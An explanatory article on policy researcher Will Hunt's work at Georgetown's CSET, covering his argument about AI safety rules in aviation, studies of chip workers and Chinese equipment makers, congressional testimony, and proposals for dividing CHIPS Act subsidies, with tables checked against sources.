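# Will Hunt: career and semiconductor policy research at Georgetown's CSET

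## Education and early work on AI safety rules in aviation, to 2020

Will Hunt is an American policy researcher who has written mostly about semiconductors. Hunt did most of this work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and later advised the US Commerce Department office that administers chip subsidies. Hunt's earlier, smaller body of work dealt with aviation and the safety rules that manufacturers and air traffic controllers would need before they could use artificial intelligence (AI).

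Chips matter to AI policy because very few companies can make the ones that advanced AI systems run on. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides these chips into three components. Logic wafers, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, do the computing. High-bandwidth memory, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, feeds data to the logic at speed. Advanced packaging, also supplied by TSMC, joins the two. Demand is about as concentrated as supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging.

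A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI can focus on a handful of companies and their suppliers. Hunt has mostly studied which of them the United States should subsidise, keep at home or stop from selling to China. The National Academies' report *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) lists Hunt's 2022 study of chip manufacturing among earlier reports on its subject.

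### How companies make a chip, and where

In *Microelectronics*, written testimony for a subcommittee of the House intelligence committee, Hunt (2021) divided chip production into three stages: design; manufacturing, which takes place in factories called fabs; and assembly, testing and packaging. Designers lay out the circuits with specialised software, called electronic design automation (EDA), and often license ready-made pieces of design, called core IP. "Fabless" firms such as Nvidia only design chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. A few firms, including Intel, both design and manufacture chips.

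A fab starts with a disk of silicon called a wafer. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin describes the cycle that follows. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, a photolithography tool uses light to draw the circuit pattern in the film, and etching tools carve the pattern and remove the leftover material. The fab repeats these steps to add more layers, flattening the wafer dozens of times in the process. Packaging firms then turn the finished wafer into separate, protected chips and test them.

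The industry calls all these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). The hardest to build are the photolithography tools that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers need these tools to mass-produce the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV tools. Each machine of the generation that Lin describes was about the size of a bus and cost $150 million.

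No country does all of this alone. At the hearing where Hunt testified, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Jackie Speier, said that a single chip can travel to more than 70 countries during production, a figure in the transcript, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Microelectronics* (2021). The table below gives each country's share of the value that the industry added in 2022. The numbers come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a trade body's report with Boston Consulting Group, and Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, reprints them. (Tung is Taiwan's representative to Singapore and has a case to make for the island, but the table is the consultants' own.)

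| Activity | Share of industry's value added | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and core IP | 3% | US 68%, EU 25% |
| Design of logic chips | 30% | US 65%, Taiwan 11% |
| Design of memory chips | 9% | South Korea 60%, US 25% |
| Design of analog and other chips | 17% | US 41%, Japan 18%, EU 17% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 12% | US 47%, Japan 25%, EU 18% |
| Materials | 5% | Taiwan 28%, South Korea 18%, China 18% |
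| Wafer fabrication | 19% | China 24%, Taiwan 18%, Japan 17%, South Korea 17% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 6% | China 30%, Taiwan 28% |

The consultants counted fabrication and packaging by factory location, and everything else by company headquarters. China's 24% of fabrication therefore includes foreign-owned plants, and it does not measure how advanced the chips are. Hunt told the subcommittee in 2021 that China had considerable low-end capacity and none at the leading edge, while Taiwan made almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips. His description of China is now dated. Lin notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC has since produced 7-nanometre chips, reportedly with an older kind of lithography tool. Taiwan still leads, and by Tung's figures TSMC alone took 72.3% of the world's foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

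Broad categories also hide narrower segments that a single country dominates. In 2024, by CSET's count, Dutch companies had 79% of the market for lithography tools and American companies had 61% of the market for deposition tools. In Lin's figures, from about 2021, the American share of design software was 96%. Analysts call such a necessary input a chokepoint because its few suppliers can deny it to everyone else. Much of Hunt's later policy advice relies on this idea.

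### The think tank

Georgetown opened CSET in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which filed the award under "potential risks from advanced AI". CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In its launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university promised nonpartisan analysis of what AI and other emerging technologies mean for national security. A later grant agreement with Open Philanthropy brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million.

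CSET's unusual emphasis on data and its main funder's motives both bear on how to read Hunt's work there. In *The Chipmakers*, Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020) told a chip industry audience that by November 2020 CSET had a data science team of more than ten people and could translate Chinese and Russian sources in-house. The funder was motivated by concern about the risks of advanced AI, which doesn't discredit any particular finding but is relevant to weighing CSET's advice on restricting chip technology.

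### Education and first research posts

According to CSET's staff biography, the fullest public account of Hunt's education, Hunt attended Deep Springs College, a very small two-year college on a ranch in the California desert. Hunt then took a BA at Yale and an MA at the University of California, Berkeley, and went on to doctoral study in political science there. Before joining CSET, Hunt was a policy researcher at the University of Oxford and held a research post at the AI Security Initiative, a programme of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

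The biography gives no years for any of these, so the order of the two posts is uncertain. It also omits the subject of the Yale degree and the department at Oxford. The first firm dates are from November 2020. On 5 November, Hunt presented research on the chip workforce as a CSET research analyst. An author's note in Fortune later that month describes Hunt as a CSET analyst, a Berkeley PhD student and a former graduate researcher at the AI Security Initiative. Hunt had therefore left the Berkeley research post and moved into chip research by then. CSET's biography, which lists the Commerce Department job as a past position, says Hunt is still completing the doctorate.

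### The argument about aviation

The Fortune piece is an opinion article for business readers, based on a longer white paper that Hunt had written for the AI Security Initiative. Hunt argued in the article that a lack of rules was slowing AI down in aviation. Many people in Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration of the time, believed instead that new rules would slow AI down.

The article opens with Andy Taylor, a career air traffic controller at London's Heathrow airport, who was leading an AI project for NATS, the British air traffic control provider. Each time an aircraft clears the runway, a controller has to notice and tell the next aircraft that the runway is free. The task is simple and repetitive, and it distracts the controller from everything else on the tarmac. Heathrow's flights are booked end to end from 6:00 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., so even short delays add up. Taylor wanted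 a computer vision system to do the job by itself. According to Hunt, the biggest obstacle was that aviation had no safety regulations for AI.

Aviation already has many safety rules, but Hunt described them as deeply incompatible with AI. Engineers certify aircraft using a logic-based approach that considers every possible input and output. A component with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, and an engineer can list them all with the correct output for each. A greyscale camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long and far too large for engineers to list every case.

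The number of possible inputs is only part of the problem, since ordinary flight software also has more than anyone could test one at a time. Engineers handle this by reasoning about ranges of inputs. If a line of code compares altitude with a threshold, the software treats every altitude above the threshold the same way, so a few well-chosen tests cover them all. Hunt pointed out that many AI models can react differently to even slight changes in the input, so a few tests don't provide the same assurance. A model might produce different answers for two pictures of an empty runway that look identical to a controller.

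Regulators therefore cannot fix the problem by rewording the existing rules. Hunt thought they would need new technical research on AI systems whose behaviour people can predict and explain, and then new standards for measuring safety. Until those exist, a company has to build its safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) from nothing. Taylor told Hunt that "there's no guidance or requirements that I can point to".

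Hunt wrote that Boeing, Airbus and the air traffic control firms all knew rules for AI were coming, and that most were reluctant to invest seriously in a product those rules might later exclude. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system costs $50 million to develop and would earn $80 million if the eventual rules allow it. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected earnings are $40 million, which is $10 million less than the cost. If the rules are already out and the system meets them, the same project makes a profit of $30 million. Firms therefore have a reason to wait for the rules, and if most of them wait, adoption stalls.

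Hunt predicted that writing the standards would take years or even decades without more resources for regulators and strong leadership from the White House. He expected a few companies like NATS to go ahead anyway, at a higher risk of accidents. He therefore urged business leaders to push the incoming Biden administration to prioritize AI safety research and rules that support innovation. He also suggested that companies develop their own prototypes, and pointed to OpenAI's proposal for "regulatory markets" in AI governance.

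### How far the argument carries

The mechanism is plausible for aviation because new safety-critical systems need approval before they can be used in an aircraft or a control tower. Without rules for AI, that approval is effectively unavailable or, at best, slow, expensive and uncertain. Many industries don't require prior approval, and there the absence of rules speeds adoption because companies can simply launch their products. Hunt partly conceded this by allowing that a hands-off approach might foster innovation on the internet. The article still extends its conclusion to health care and the military without examining a case from either in detail. The extension may well hold in medicine, which has its own approval requirements, but evidence from one heavily regulated industry can't establish it.

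The evidence on investment is also thin. Hunt reported that firms were holding back but gave no figures, and the one company he described in any detail, NATS, was going ahead. Firms might have hesitated for other reasons, such as immature technology or fear of liability after a crash.

A harder problem for Hunt's argument is that, if regulators need new science before they can write good standards, the missing science holds AI back at least as much as the missing rules. A government eager to regulate in 2020 could have published requirements quickly and still not have known how to check a neural network against them. Hunt partly addresses this by proposing safety research alongside regulation. But the need for that research weakens the contrast with the Trump administration's light touch, because some of the delay would have happened under any president.

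Later research supports part of Hunt's diagnosis. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a case study of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that the agency's existing legal powers already let it govern AI, both in air traffic control and on board aircraft. However, the agency lacked up-to-date procedures for software assurance, testing, personnel training and data management, among other things. This finding is close to Hunt's complaint about certification, though it also suggests that the FAA could do much of the work without a new law from Congress. The study also identified in-house expertise as a common difficulty for federal agencies trying to govern AI, which supports Hunt's call for more resources for regulators.

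Years after the article, Congress was still at an early stage in regulating AI. Aerospace America reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a licensed pilot who had chaired the House task force on AI, told an aviation summit that members were still thinking about what the guardrails should be. His remark fits Hunt's forecast of a slow process, but it has little bearing on certification because he was talking about federal AI regulation in general and about people misusing AI.

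## Studies of chip workers and China's equipment makers, 2020 to 2021

Hunt had been publishing on chips for about six months when the aviation article came out. On 15 May 2020 TSMC announced plans for a $12 billion factory in Arizona. Intel was also considering new American plants, and US officials were courting Samsung. On 28 May Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot, a CSET research fellow who worked on talent and immigration, responded with an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, *America's Supply Chain Needs High-Skilled Migrants*. It warned that the new immigration limits President Trump was considering could sabotage the effort to bring chipmaking back to the United States and cost American jobs.

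That argument depends on how many of the industry's engineers are immigrants and whether Americans could replace them. Hunt and Zwetsloot tried to answer both questions in *The Chipmakers*, which CSET published in September 2020.

### The chip workforce

Workers are especially important in chipmaking because of tacit know-how, the engineering skill that people learn on the job and can't fully write down. A company can buy the machines, license the designs and still fail to make good chips. Hunt and Zwetsloot used Taiwan as their main example. In the 1970s it had a handful of chip firms and was losing its best engineers to the United States. The government kept in touch with these engineers and gave them reasons to return. Morris Chang, who had a Stanford doctorate and had worked at Texas Instruments for 25 years, moved to Taiwan in the mid-1980s and founded TSMC. By 1998, returnees trained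 in the United States had founded 109 of the 222 firms in Taiwan's main science park.

No government dataset isolates American chip engineers, so the authors pieced the workforce together from six sources.

| Dataset | What it could show | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey (Census Bureau), 2012–2016 | Workers' birthplace and citizenship | 41% of about 220,000 high-skilled technical workers came from abroad | Covers all electronic components and leaves out firms that only design chips |
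| Patent holders' migration (World Intellectual Property Organization), 2000–2010 | Where inventors in electrical engineering moved | More than 100,000 moved to the US | Many of the patents have nothing to do with chips |
| Postsecondary education data (Department of Education), 2016–2017 | Degrees by field | International students earned 67% of master's degrees and 48% of doctorates | Counts whole fields, such as computer science |
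| Survey of graduate students (National Science Foundation), 1990–2018 | Enrolment over time | Americans flat at about 90,000, international students up from 50,000 to 140,000 | Covers only electrical engineering and computer science |
| Survey of new doctorates (National Science Foundation), 2002–2017 | Graduates' plans | Over 80% of international PhD graduates planned to stay | Records intentions, and only for PhDs |
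| Green card applications (Department of Labor), 2010–2018 | Employer, nationality and field of study | Equipment makers and fabs draw on more disciplines than design firms | Ten companies, no US citizens, and no field of study for 43% of applicants |

The report's best-known claim, that about 40% of high-skilled chip workers in the United States were born abroad, comes from the 41% figure. To calculate it, the authors reviewed 279 occupations by hand and kept those that were both technical and highly skilled, mostly engineers, programmers and their managers. About a third of the workers held these jobs. Of that third, 10% were born in India and 5% in China. Those born in China numbered roughly 12,000, and about half of them were naturalised US citizens.

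But the Census category is much wider than the chip industry. It contains about 700,000 workers, while the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the whole chip workforce at about 240,000, including 56,400 at fabless firms that the category omits. Only about a quarter of the people in the category therefore work in chips, so the 41% describes engineers in the electronics industry. The share for chips could be higher, since design firms sponsor many foreign engineers for green cards, but the data don't show whether it is. Hunt and Zwetsloot described these problems in an appendix and wrote that, where they had to choose, they had preferred to include too much rather than too little.

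The enrolment series has a similar problem, because computer science graduates can go to a bank or a social media company as easily as to a chip designer. It shows the size of the pool chip firms recruit from, and that almost all the pool's growth since 1990 has come from abroad. It doesn't show why American enrolment stayed flat. One possible reason is that Americans can start work straight after a bachelor's degree, while a further US degree also helps foreigners enter the American job market. If so, fellowships for American students, which Hunt later proposed, might have less effect than the flat enrolment suggests.

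The report's summary states that more than 80% of international PhD graduates stay in the country, but that figure comes from a survey of what new graduates planned to do. The authors checked these plans against a study by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which found that 76% of international engineering PhDs and 77% of those in computer science and mathematics were still in the country five years later. The plans were therefore slightly optimistic but broadly right. Much less is known about people with master's degrees, who make up roughly 85% of the graduates in these fields.

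The green card records are the most original part of the study, since they link individual workers to employers and so to stages of production. At Broadcom, Qualcomm and Nvidia, almost three-quarters of the applicants who listed a field had studied electrical, electronic or computer engineering. At the equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, less than a third had, and many of the rest were mechanical engineers, chemists or materials scientists. Hunt and Zwetsloot concluded that the government should fund the physical sciences and engineering broadly. (Their evidence on fabs is weaker, as it comes from one company, GlobalFoundries.)

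#### Was there a shortage?

The report is least convincing on whether the industry was short of workers. In a 2017 survey, 91% of chip executives expected a "critical" or "severe" shortage by 2020, but employers have an interest in a larger supply of engineers. Wages are better evidence of a shortage, having risen by 4.4% a year since 2001, faster than in the economy as a whole. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment in the wider components industry would fall by 10.6% between 2018 and 2028, and by about 5% among high-skilled technical workers. The authors still expected demand for skilled workers to hold up, because the forecast came before the political push for new American fabs. That was a reasonable bet in 2020, though they had no estimate of how many workers such fabs would need until Hunt produced one in 2022.

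#### What Hunt and Zwetsloot recommended

At a minimum, they wanted the government to keep Optional Practical Training, a programme that lets foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States for up to three years after their degree. Intel hired about 1,500 people a year through it, 80% of its foreign hires. Congress could also abolish the per-country limits on green cards, which left an Indian with a graduate degree facing an estimated wait of 39 to 89 years. It could issue more work visas and green cards overall, though they thought this was politically infeasible at the time. They also wanted more money for American students, provided steadily because sudden increases in life sciences funding had once produced a glut of researchers.

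Taiwan's example also supports the opposite policy, because if returning engineers built TSMC, they could also build a Chinese rival. Hunt and Zwetsloot found no evidence of a large outflow to China, and they quoted James Lewis, a former US official, who called China's recruitment programmes "good at recruitment, bad at retention". But they conceded that a few people might be enough. A high average stay rate is only partly reassuring, because the damage depends on who leaves and what they know.

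They recommended keeping restrictions on people narrow and relying more on other protections, such as screening foreign investment and improving cybersecurity. They cited research showing that chip companies that cannot hire foreign staff in the United States may move the work abroad, where the technology could be easier to steal.

### China's equipment makers

Hunt's next major study was about what would help Chinese firms learn to build the machines that fabs need. He wrote *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* with his CSET colleagues Saif M. Khan and Dahlia Peterson, and it came out in March 2021.

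Khan had already supplied much of the framework. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which he published with Mann and Peterson in January 2021, assessed which countries were strong at each stage of production. In a policy brief the same month, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported advanced chips. They could then refuse to supply chips for dangerous military uses or surveillance, while still selling China chips for ordinary commerce. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies to escape this dependence. But of an initial $12.7 billion that Khan examined, 65% had gone to fabs and only 8% to equipment and materials, so China's new fabs would still have to buy foreign tools.

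According to CSET's summary of the March report, Chinese firms were seriously weak in almost every type of equipment, especially photolithography and the tools that measure and inspect wafers. Hunt, Khan and Peterson thought China could still catch up, and that its chances depended on five "accelerants". The table matches each one with the relevant recommendations.

| Accelerant | How it helps Chinese equipment firms | Recommended response |
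|---|---|---|
| Components | They can buy specialised parts abroad and assemble them into tools | Control exports of key parts, and look for further chokepoints among them |
| Government subsidies | They receive billions of dollars | Study and publicise the subsidies, challenge illegal ones at the World Trade Organization, and consider easing export controls if China cuts them |
| Explicit knowledge | They can take foreign tools apart or steal designs | Control technical data and the advanced tools themselves, and screen investments |
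| Tacit know-how | They can hire engineers with experience at foreign firms | Screen investments, and make it easier for foreign engineers to stay |
| Collaboration with fabs | Buyers test their tools and report the faults | Slow China's advanced fabs by controlling equipment, and fund research and training so that leading firms stay ahead |

Components are the most distinctive item. Equipment makers buy lasers, optics and other parts from specialists, so if the allies banned only finished machines, a Chinese firm could import the hardest parts and assemble its own machine. The authors therefore wanted controls on the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics inside EUV tools. They also wanted to control the light sources for argon fluoride immersion tools, the older generation, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. China could develop all these parts itself,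 but that would take years and a lot of money.

Subsidies look like the least urgent of the five, since the authors thought China was probably offering its equipment firms more money than they could use efficiently. Parts, skills and customers were scarcer.

Customers are scarce because a new tool rarely works well at first. A fab has to run it for a long time and report every fault before it processes enough wafers an hour and enough of the chips work. Chinese firms had struggled to find fabs willing to do this. The recommended export controls might well make it easier, because a Chinese fab that can buy the best American or Japanese tool has little reason to put up with a worse domestic one. Once controls remove that choice, the fab has a strong reason to help a local supplier improve. The case for controls is therefore strongest where China is furthest from making its own substitute, as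 in lithography, and weaker for simpler tools. This fits CSET's later finding that Chinese firms gained market share in etching, deposition and polishing tools between 2019 and 2024, while lithography still held them back.

#### The 1,100 engineers

Hunt, Khan and Peterson estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at equipment firms outside China. This group is much smaller than the 12,000 Chinese-born workers in *The Chipmakers*. Those workers were all in the United States, worked across the electronics industry and included naturalised citizens. CSET's summary gives no margin of error for the 1,100, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Few of these engineers returned to China, but those who did took valuable skills with them and often got top jobs.

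American law already provides a way to stop these employees from seeing sensitive technology. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* explains that export controls also cover Chinese nationals who acquire controlled software or intellectual property inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". Under the law, an engineer who shows controlled technical data to a Chinese colleague in California has exported it to China, and the employer may need a licence first.

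The three authors wanted the government to use this rule less, with more exemptions and faster licences, and to tighten control of technical data going to China itself. Strict licensing could drive out more engineers than it kept from returning to China. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American rules covered all 1,100 engineers and 3% of them, or 33 people, would return to China in a given year. If strict licensing stopped all of those returns but frustrated the other engineers so much that 10% of them quit, more than 100 experienced people would be looking for work, and Chinese firms would be eager to hire them. The real percentages are unknown, and if far fewer of the other engineers quit, strict licensing would be the better policy. Khan had made the same recommendation in the January brief, arguing similarly that the existing rules risked driving foreign workers to competitors.

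### The House testimony

In July 2021 Hunt drew on both lines of research in testimony to the House intelligence subcommittee. The CHIPS for America Act had become law at the start of the year, but Congress had not yet funded it. Hunt's *Testimony before the Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR) Subcommittee* (2021) called funding the act an immediate priority because a disruption to Taiwan's chipmaking could be devastating.

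Because new fabs would need experienced staff quickly, Hunt proposed a capped number of visas, "perhaps 1,000 per year", with a path to citizenship for Taiwanese and South Korean specialists who had already worked in the chip industry. Fellowships for American graduate students would help only in the longer run. He also recommended that Congress fund research into computers that use less energy and into security features for AI chips.

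To protect all this, Hunt wanted the United States and its allies to control advanced lithography tools, certain materials, and the software that China needed to build and run advanced fabs. Officials would refuse licences by default. He also suggested negotiating limits on future subsidies with China, to keep governments out of a "zero-sum race to the bottom".

Hunt's footnotes show that much of this came from colleagues. The account of which countries lead in each part of the industry is from Khan, Mann and Peterson. The list of items to control repeats Khan's brief almost word for word, and Khan had also proposed offering looser export controls when bargaining with China over subsidies. The plan for a public-private body to advise researchers on security came from Melissa Flagg and Zachary Arnold. The workforce numbers came from Hunt's work with Zwetsloot, and the case for having intelligence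 agencies map the equipment supply chain came from the March report. Hunt cited forthcoming CSET research for the claim that new fabs would need many specialised workers.

Hunt told the subcommittee that about 40% of American semiconductor workers were foreign-born, but *The Chipmakers* had found this only for high-skilled technical workers in an industry broader than semiconductors. Speier, who chaired the hearing, cited the enrolment figures in her opening statement and called them alarming.

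#### Objections at the hearing

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official who testified beside Hunt, disagreed with him on subsidies and export controls. She thought the government was badly placed to pick winners and urged "extreme caution" before it subsidised suppliers. She accepted that export controls usually bring a short-term advantage, but said "there is no finish line". In her view, controls often backfire because they push other countries to develop their own technology, and because they shelter American firms from competition while limiting their markets.

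Representative Jim Himes doubted the subsidies for another reason. An industry witness had just estimated that China was at least ten years from self-sufficiency and might never reach it. Himes asked why Congress should spend about $50 billion on technology that would look completely different by then. Hunt agreed that an endless subsidy contest would be a bad result. His written testimony contains a better answer to Himes. The danger was that an earthquake or a war would cut off Taiwan's chips, which could happen long before China became self-sufficient. The testimony has less of an answer to Porter, because Hunt treated controls as a way to preserve the allies' lead and didn't weigh how much they might speed up Chinese firms.

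#### Recruiting abroad without losing technology

Nobody at the hearing disputed the need for foreign talent, but Hunt had to explain how the United States could recruit more foreigners into an industry whose secrets it wanted to keep. He proposed strict limits on machines, parts and data but only light ones on people. The new visas would go to Taiwanese and South Koreans, and the path to citizenship would encourage them to settle. For other applicants, better use of public information would help visa officers spot espionage, which Hunt described as "rare but damaging".

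This is a sensible division, since a lithography machine can't be copied from memory and most engineers don't want to steal anything. But Hunt did not discuss how the visas would draw away some of the most valuable workers in Taiwan and South Korea, the allies whose cooperation the export controls need. Taiwan was already worried about Chinese recruiters. The loss would be small if TSMC moved its own staff to Arizona, and larger if American firms hired them away.

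Hunt and Zwetsloot argued in *Want to secure U.S. supply chains?* (2022), an opinion piece for The Hill, that money would not be enough without more scientists and engineers. Congress did not take up the larger reforms. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, found that immigration law had barely changed since 1990 for permanent residents and since 2000 for temporary workers, and that employers sought more than three times as many of the main skilled-work visas as the government issued. A special visa for chip workers was still only a proposal in 2025, when the Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* called it the "Chipmaker's Visa".

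## Where to spend CHIPS Act money and who would staff the fabs, 2022

Six months after Hunt's House testimony, Congress still hadn't funded the CHIPS for America Act. The Senate had passed a bill with $39 billion for chip factories, including $2 billion reserved for older types of chip. In *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hunt (2022) proposed how the Commerce Department should divide the other $37 billion. The report's cover is dated January 2022, and the technology think tank ITIF gives the same date in its note on the report, *Nearly 93 Percent of DRAM Chips Are Produced in South Korea, China* (2022). CSET later replaced the original file with an updated version.

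### Which chips to bring home

Hunt assessed eight types of chip by how small the US share of world capacity was, how much demand came from sensitive uses, and how much production was in places at risk of disruption.

| Chip type | US share of capacity, 2021 | Share of sales for sensitive uses, 2019 | Capacity in places at risk | Hunt's priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic (5 nm) | None | 25% (all logic) | Taiwan 85%, South Korea 15% | First |
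| DRAM | 1.4% | 22% | South Korea 49%, China and Taiwan 42% | Second |
| Legacy logic (above 16 nm) | 8% | 25% (all logic) | China and Taiwan 63% | Third |
| Flash memory | 4% | 3% | South Korea 33% | None |
| Discretes (single components, such as one transistor) | 4% | 45% | China 33% | None |
| Optoelectronics | 7% | 18% | China and Taiwan 44% | None |
| Sensors | 35% | 44% | China and Taiwan 15% | None |
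| Analog | 23% | 29% | US is the top manufacturer | None |

Hunt didn't base the ranking on these numbers alone. Discretes have a higher share of sensitive uses than logic chips, and the US has very little capacity to make them, yet he allocated no money to them. One reason is that sensitive buyers spent about $34 billion on logic chips in 2019 but only $10 billion on discretes. Discretes are also fairly easy to make, so American buyers could turn to Japan and Europe if China stopped selling. Hunt's sensitive uses include cars, medical devices, military equipment and servers. He acknowledged that the sensitive shares are probably too high, because some servers only run video games.

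Hunt thought the greatest danger was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could permanently end trade with both China and Taiwan. A natural disaster could also stop production. In 1999 an earthquake closed Taiwan's main science park for six days, and memory chip prices tripled. He rated the risk in South Korea as moderate, although its memory chip plants cluster within 100 miles of Seoul, where a conflict with North Korea could disrupt them.

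Taiwan's 85% share doesn't match the data in Hunt's appendix, which gives Taiwan 360,000 of the world's 538,875 wafers a month at 4–5 nm, or 67%, and South Korea 31%. Adding the 6–7 nm generation and leaving out capacity that wasn't commercially available raises Taiwan's share to 81%. For 2022, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* gives a split of 69% to 31% for everything below 10 nm. The correction doesn't change the ranking, because the United States had no commercial capacity at 5 nm on any of these counts. But an invasion would have removed about two-thirds of the world's leading-edge capacity, not 85%.

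### The $37 billion budget

Hunt began with TSMC, which had added about 250,000 wafers a month of leading-edge capacity in the four years to 2021. He assumed that TSMC made half of all such chips, which meant the world needed another 250,000 wafers a month of capacity every two years. He then assumed this demand would grow by 5% a year, assigned a quarter of it to the United States, and divided by 35,000 wafers a month, the size of a typical fab, to get the number of fabs.

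| | 3 nm, first production 2023 | 2 nm, first production 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World demand (wafers a month) | 276,000 | 303,000 |
| US demand (a quarter) | 69,000 | 76,000 |
| Fabs needed | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Cost of one fab | $24 billion | $32 billion |
| Subsidy per fab | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Total subsidy | $10 billion | $13 billion |

Four fabs would therefore cost the government at least $23 billion, or 62% of the budget, and meet American demand until about 2027.

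The assumption about American demand is shaky because Hunt had no figure for leading-edge logic alone and used the US share of all chip sales, which is a quarter. If the true share were a third, the same calculation would give about $30 billion and leave only $7 billion for everything else. The dates were also optimistic. Fabs take two to four years to build and bring up to full output, so a programme without funding in January 2022 was very unlikely to have new ones running in 2023. Hunt called his totals a lower bound and noted that targeting later generations would cost more. Meeting full demand for the generation expected in 2028 could take another $21 billion.

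He wanted to split the four fabs between companies because one chipmaker's fabs can't quickly take over another's products. He attributed 25% of demand to Intel, 20% to Samsung and 55% to TSMC, based on American purchases of phones, tablets, computers, games consoles and servers, so he proposed one fab for Intel, one for Samsung and two for TSMC. The method counts a phone the same as a server and has no separate category for AI chips such as Nvidia's, which TSMC makes. It also allocates a leading-edge fab to Intel, which Hunt said couldn't yet match its rivals' 5 nm chips.

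The remaining $14 billion would go first to DRAM. Small DRAM plants are rarely economical, so Hunt proposed one fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, about 6% of the world total and enough for the most sensitive uses. He roughly estimated the subsidy at $5–10 billion, starting from $4 billion for a flash memory fab of the same size and raising it because DRAM needs more sophisticated machines. He suggested Micron as the recipient because it was the only large American DRAM maker, though it made almost all its advanced DRAM in Japan and Taiwan.

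The remaining $4–9 billion, depending on the price of the DRAM fab, would go to legacy logic chips. That would pay for two to five fabs at about $1.7 billion each. Hunt hoped that allies such as Germany and Japan would build more legacy fabs, freeing American money for advanced chips.

### Who would work in the fabs

In a companion brief published in February, *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, Hunt (2022) estimated how many workers this plan would need. He assumed 3,000 workers for each logic fab and 6,000 for the DRAM fab. Four advanced logic fabs (12,000 workers), three legacy fabs (9,000) and one DRAM fab (6,000) would employ 27,000 people. Three is a middle value from a range of zero to five legacy fabs, so the total could be from 18,000 to 33,000.

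Hunt then spread the 27,000 jobs across occupations in the same proportions as in the existing industry, which employed 185,000 people. He added the growth or decline that the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expected in each occupation by 2029, which brought the net gain to 24,356 jobs. He then multiplied each occupation's gain by the share of its current workers who were not US citizens, counting shrinking occupations as zero.

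| Occupation | Net new jobs | Non-citizens | Foreign workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 2,743 | 23.5% | 645 |
| Other engineers | 2,443 | 21.5% | 525 |
| Software developers | 1,612 | 27.9% | 450 |
| Materials engineers | 1,877 | 17.1% | 321 |
| Industrial engineers | 2,577 | 9.6% | 247 |
| Mechanical engineers | 1,545 | 10.9% | 168 |
| Low-skilled technical workers | 4,428 | varies | 384 |
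| Managers | 524 | varies | 67 |
| Other | 6,607 | varies | 745 |
| Total | 24,356 | | 3,552 |

(The brief's appendix has several of the final numbers beside the wrong occupations, but the multiplication shows where they belong.)

Hunt called these 3,552 people "foreign-born", but the data count only non-citizens, so the figure leaves out immigrants who have become citizens. If the 41% foreign-born share from *The Chipmakers* applied to the engineers and software developers, those jobs alone would employ about 5,200 immigrants. The figure also includes permanent residents, who don't need a new visa. Hunt's conclusion that the fabs may require more than 3,500 immigrants on top of those who would come anyway goes too far, because he also accepted that American universities and other industries could supply some of these workers.

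Hunt thought the estimate was too low. He had taken his mix of occupations from the wider electronics industry, where about a third of workers were engineers or software developers, while almost half of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree. A hiring surge could also raise the share of foreign workers, since experienced American engineers are scarce. If half of the new electrical and industrial engineers came from abroad, those two occupations would need 2,660 foreign workers instead of about 890, and the total across all occupations would rise to about 5,300.

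Higher salaries could attract more Americans, but Hunt warned that many would leave jobs in the federal government and aerospace, which also matter to national security. He again proposed capped visas for experienced Taiwanese and South Korean workers. He pointed to a bill in Congress, the Partner with Korea Act, which would have created 15,000 work visas for skilled South Koreans.

### The argument over subsidies

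By late February the House and Senate had both approved $52 billion for the chip programme but hadn't agreed on a single bill. On 27 February The Wall Street Journal published essays for and against the money under the title *Should the U.S. Government Subsidize Domestic Chip Production?* (Hunt and Lincicome, 2022). Scott Lincicome directed economics and trade research at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He and Hunt didn't reply to each other directly, but each anticipated many of the other's points.

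Hunt argued that decades of government support had made fabs cheaper to run in Taiwan and South Korea, and that subsidies would cancel this advantage. Chip engineers tend to cluster, so new fabs would also attract more of the industry. Delay would be expensive, because a single plant might cost more than $50 billion by 2030.

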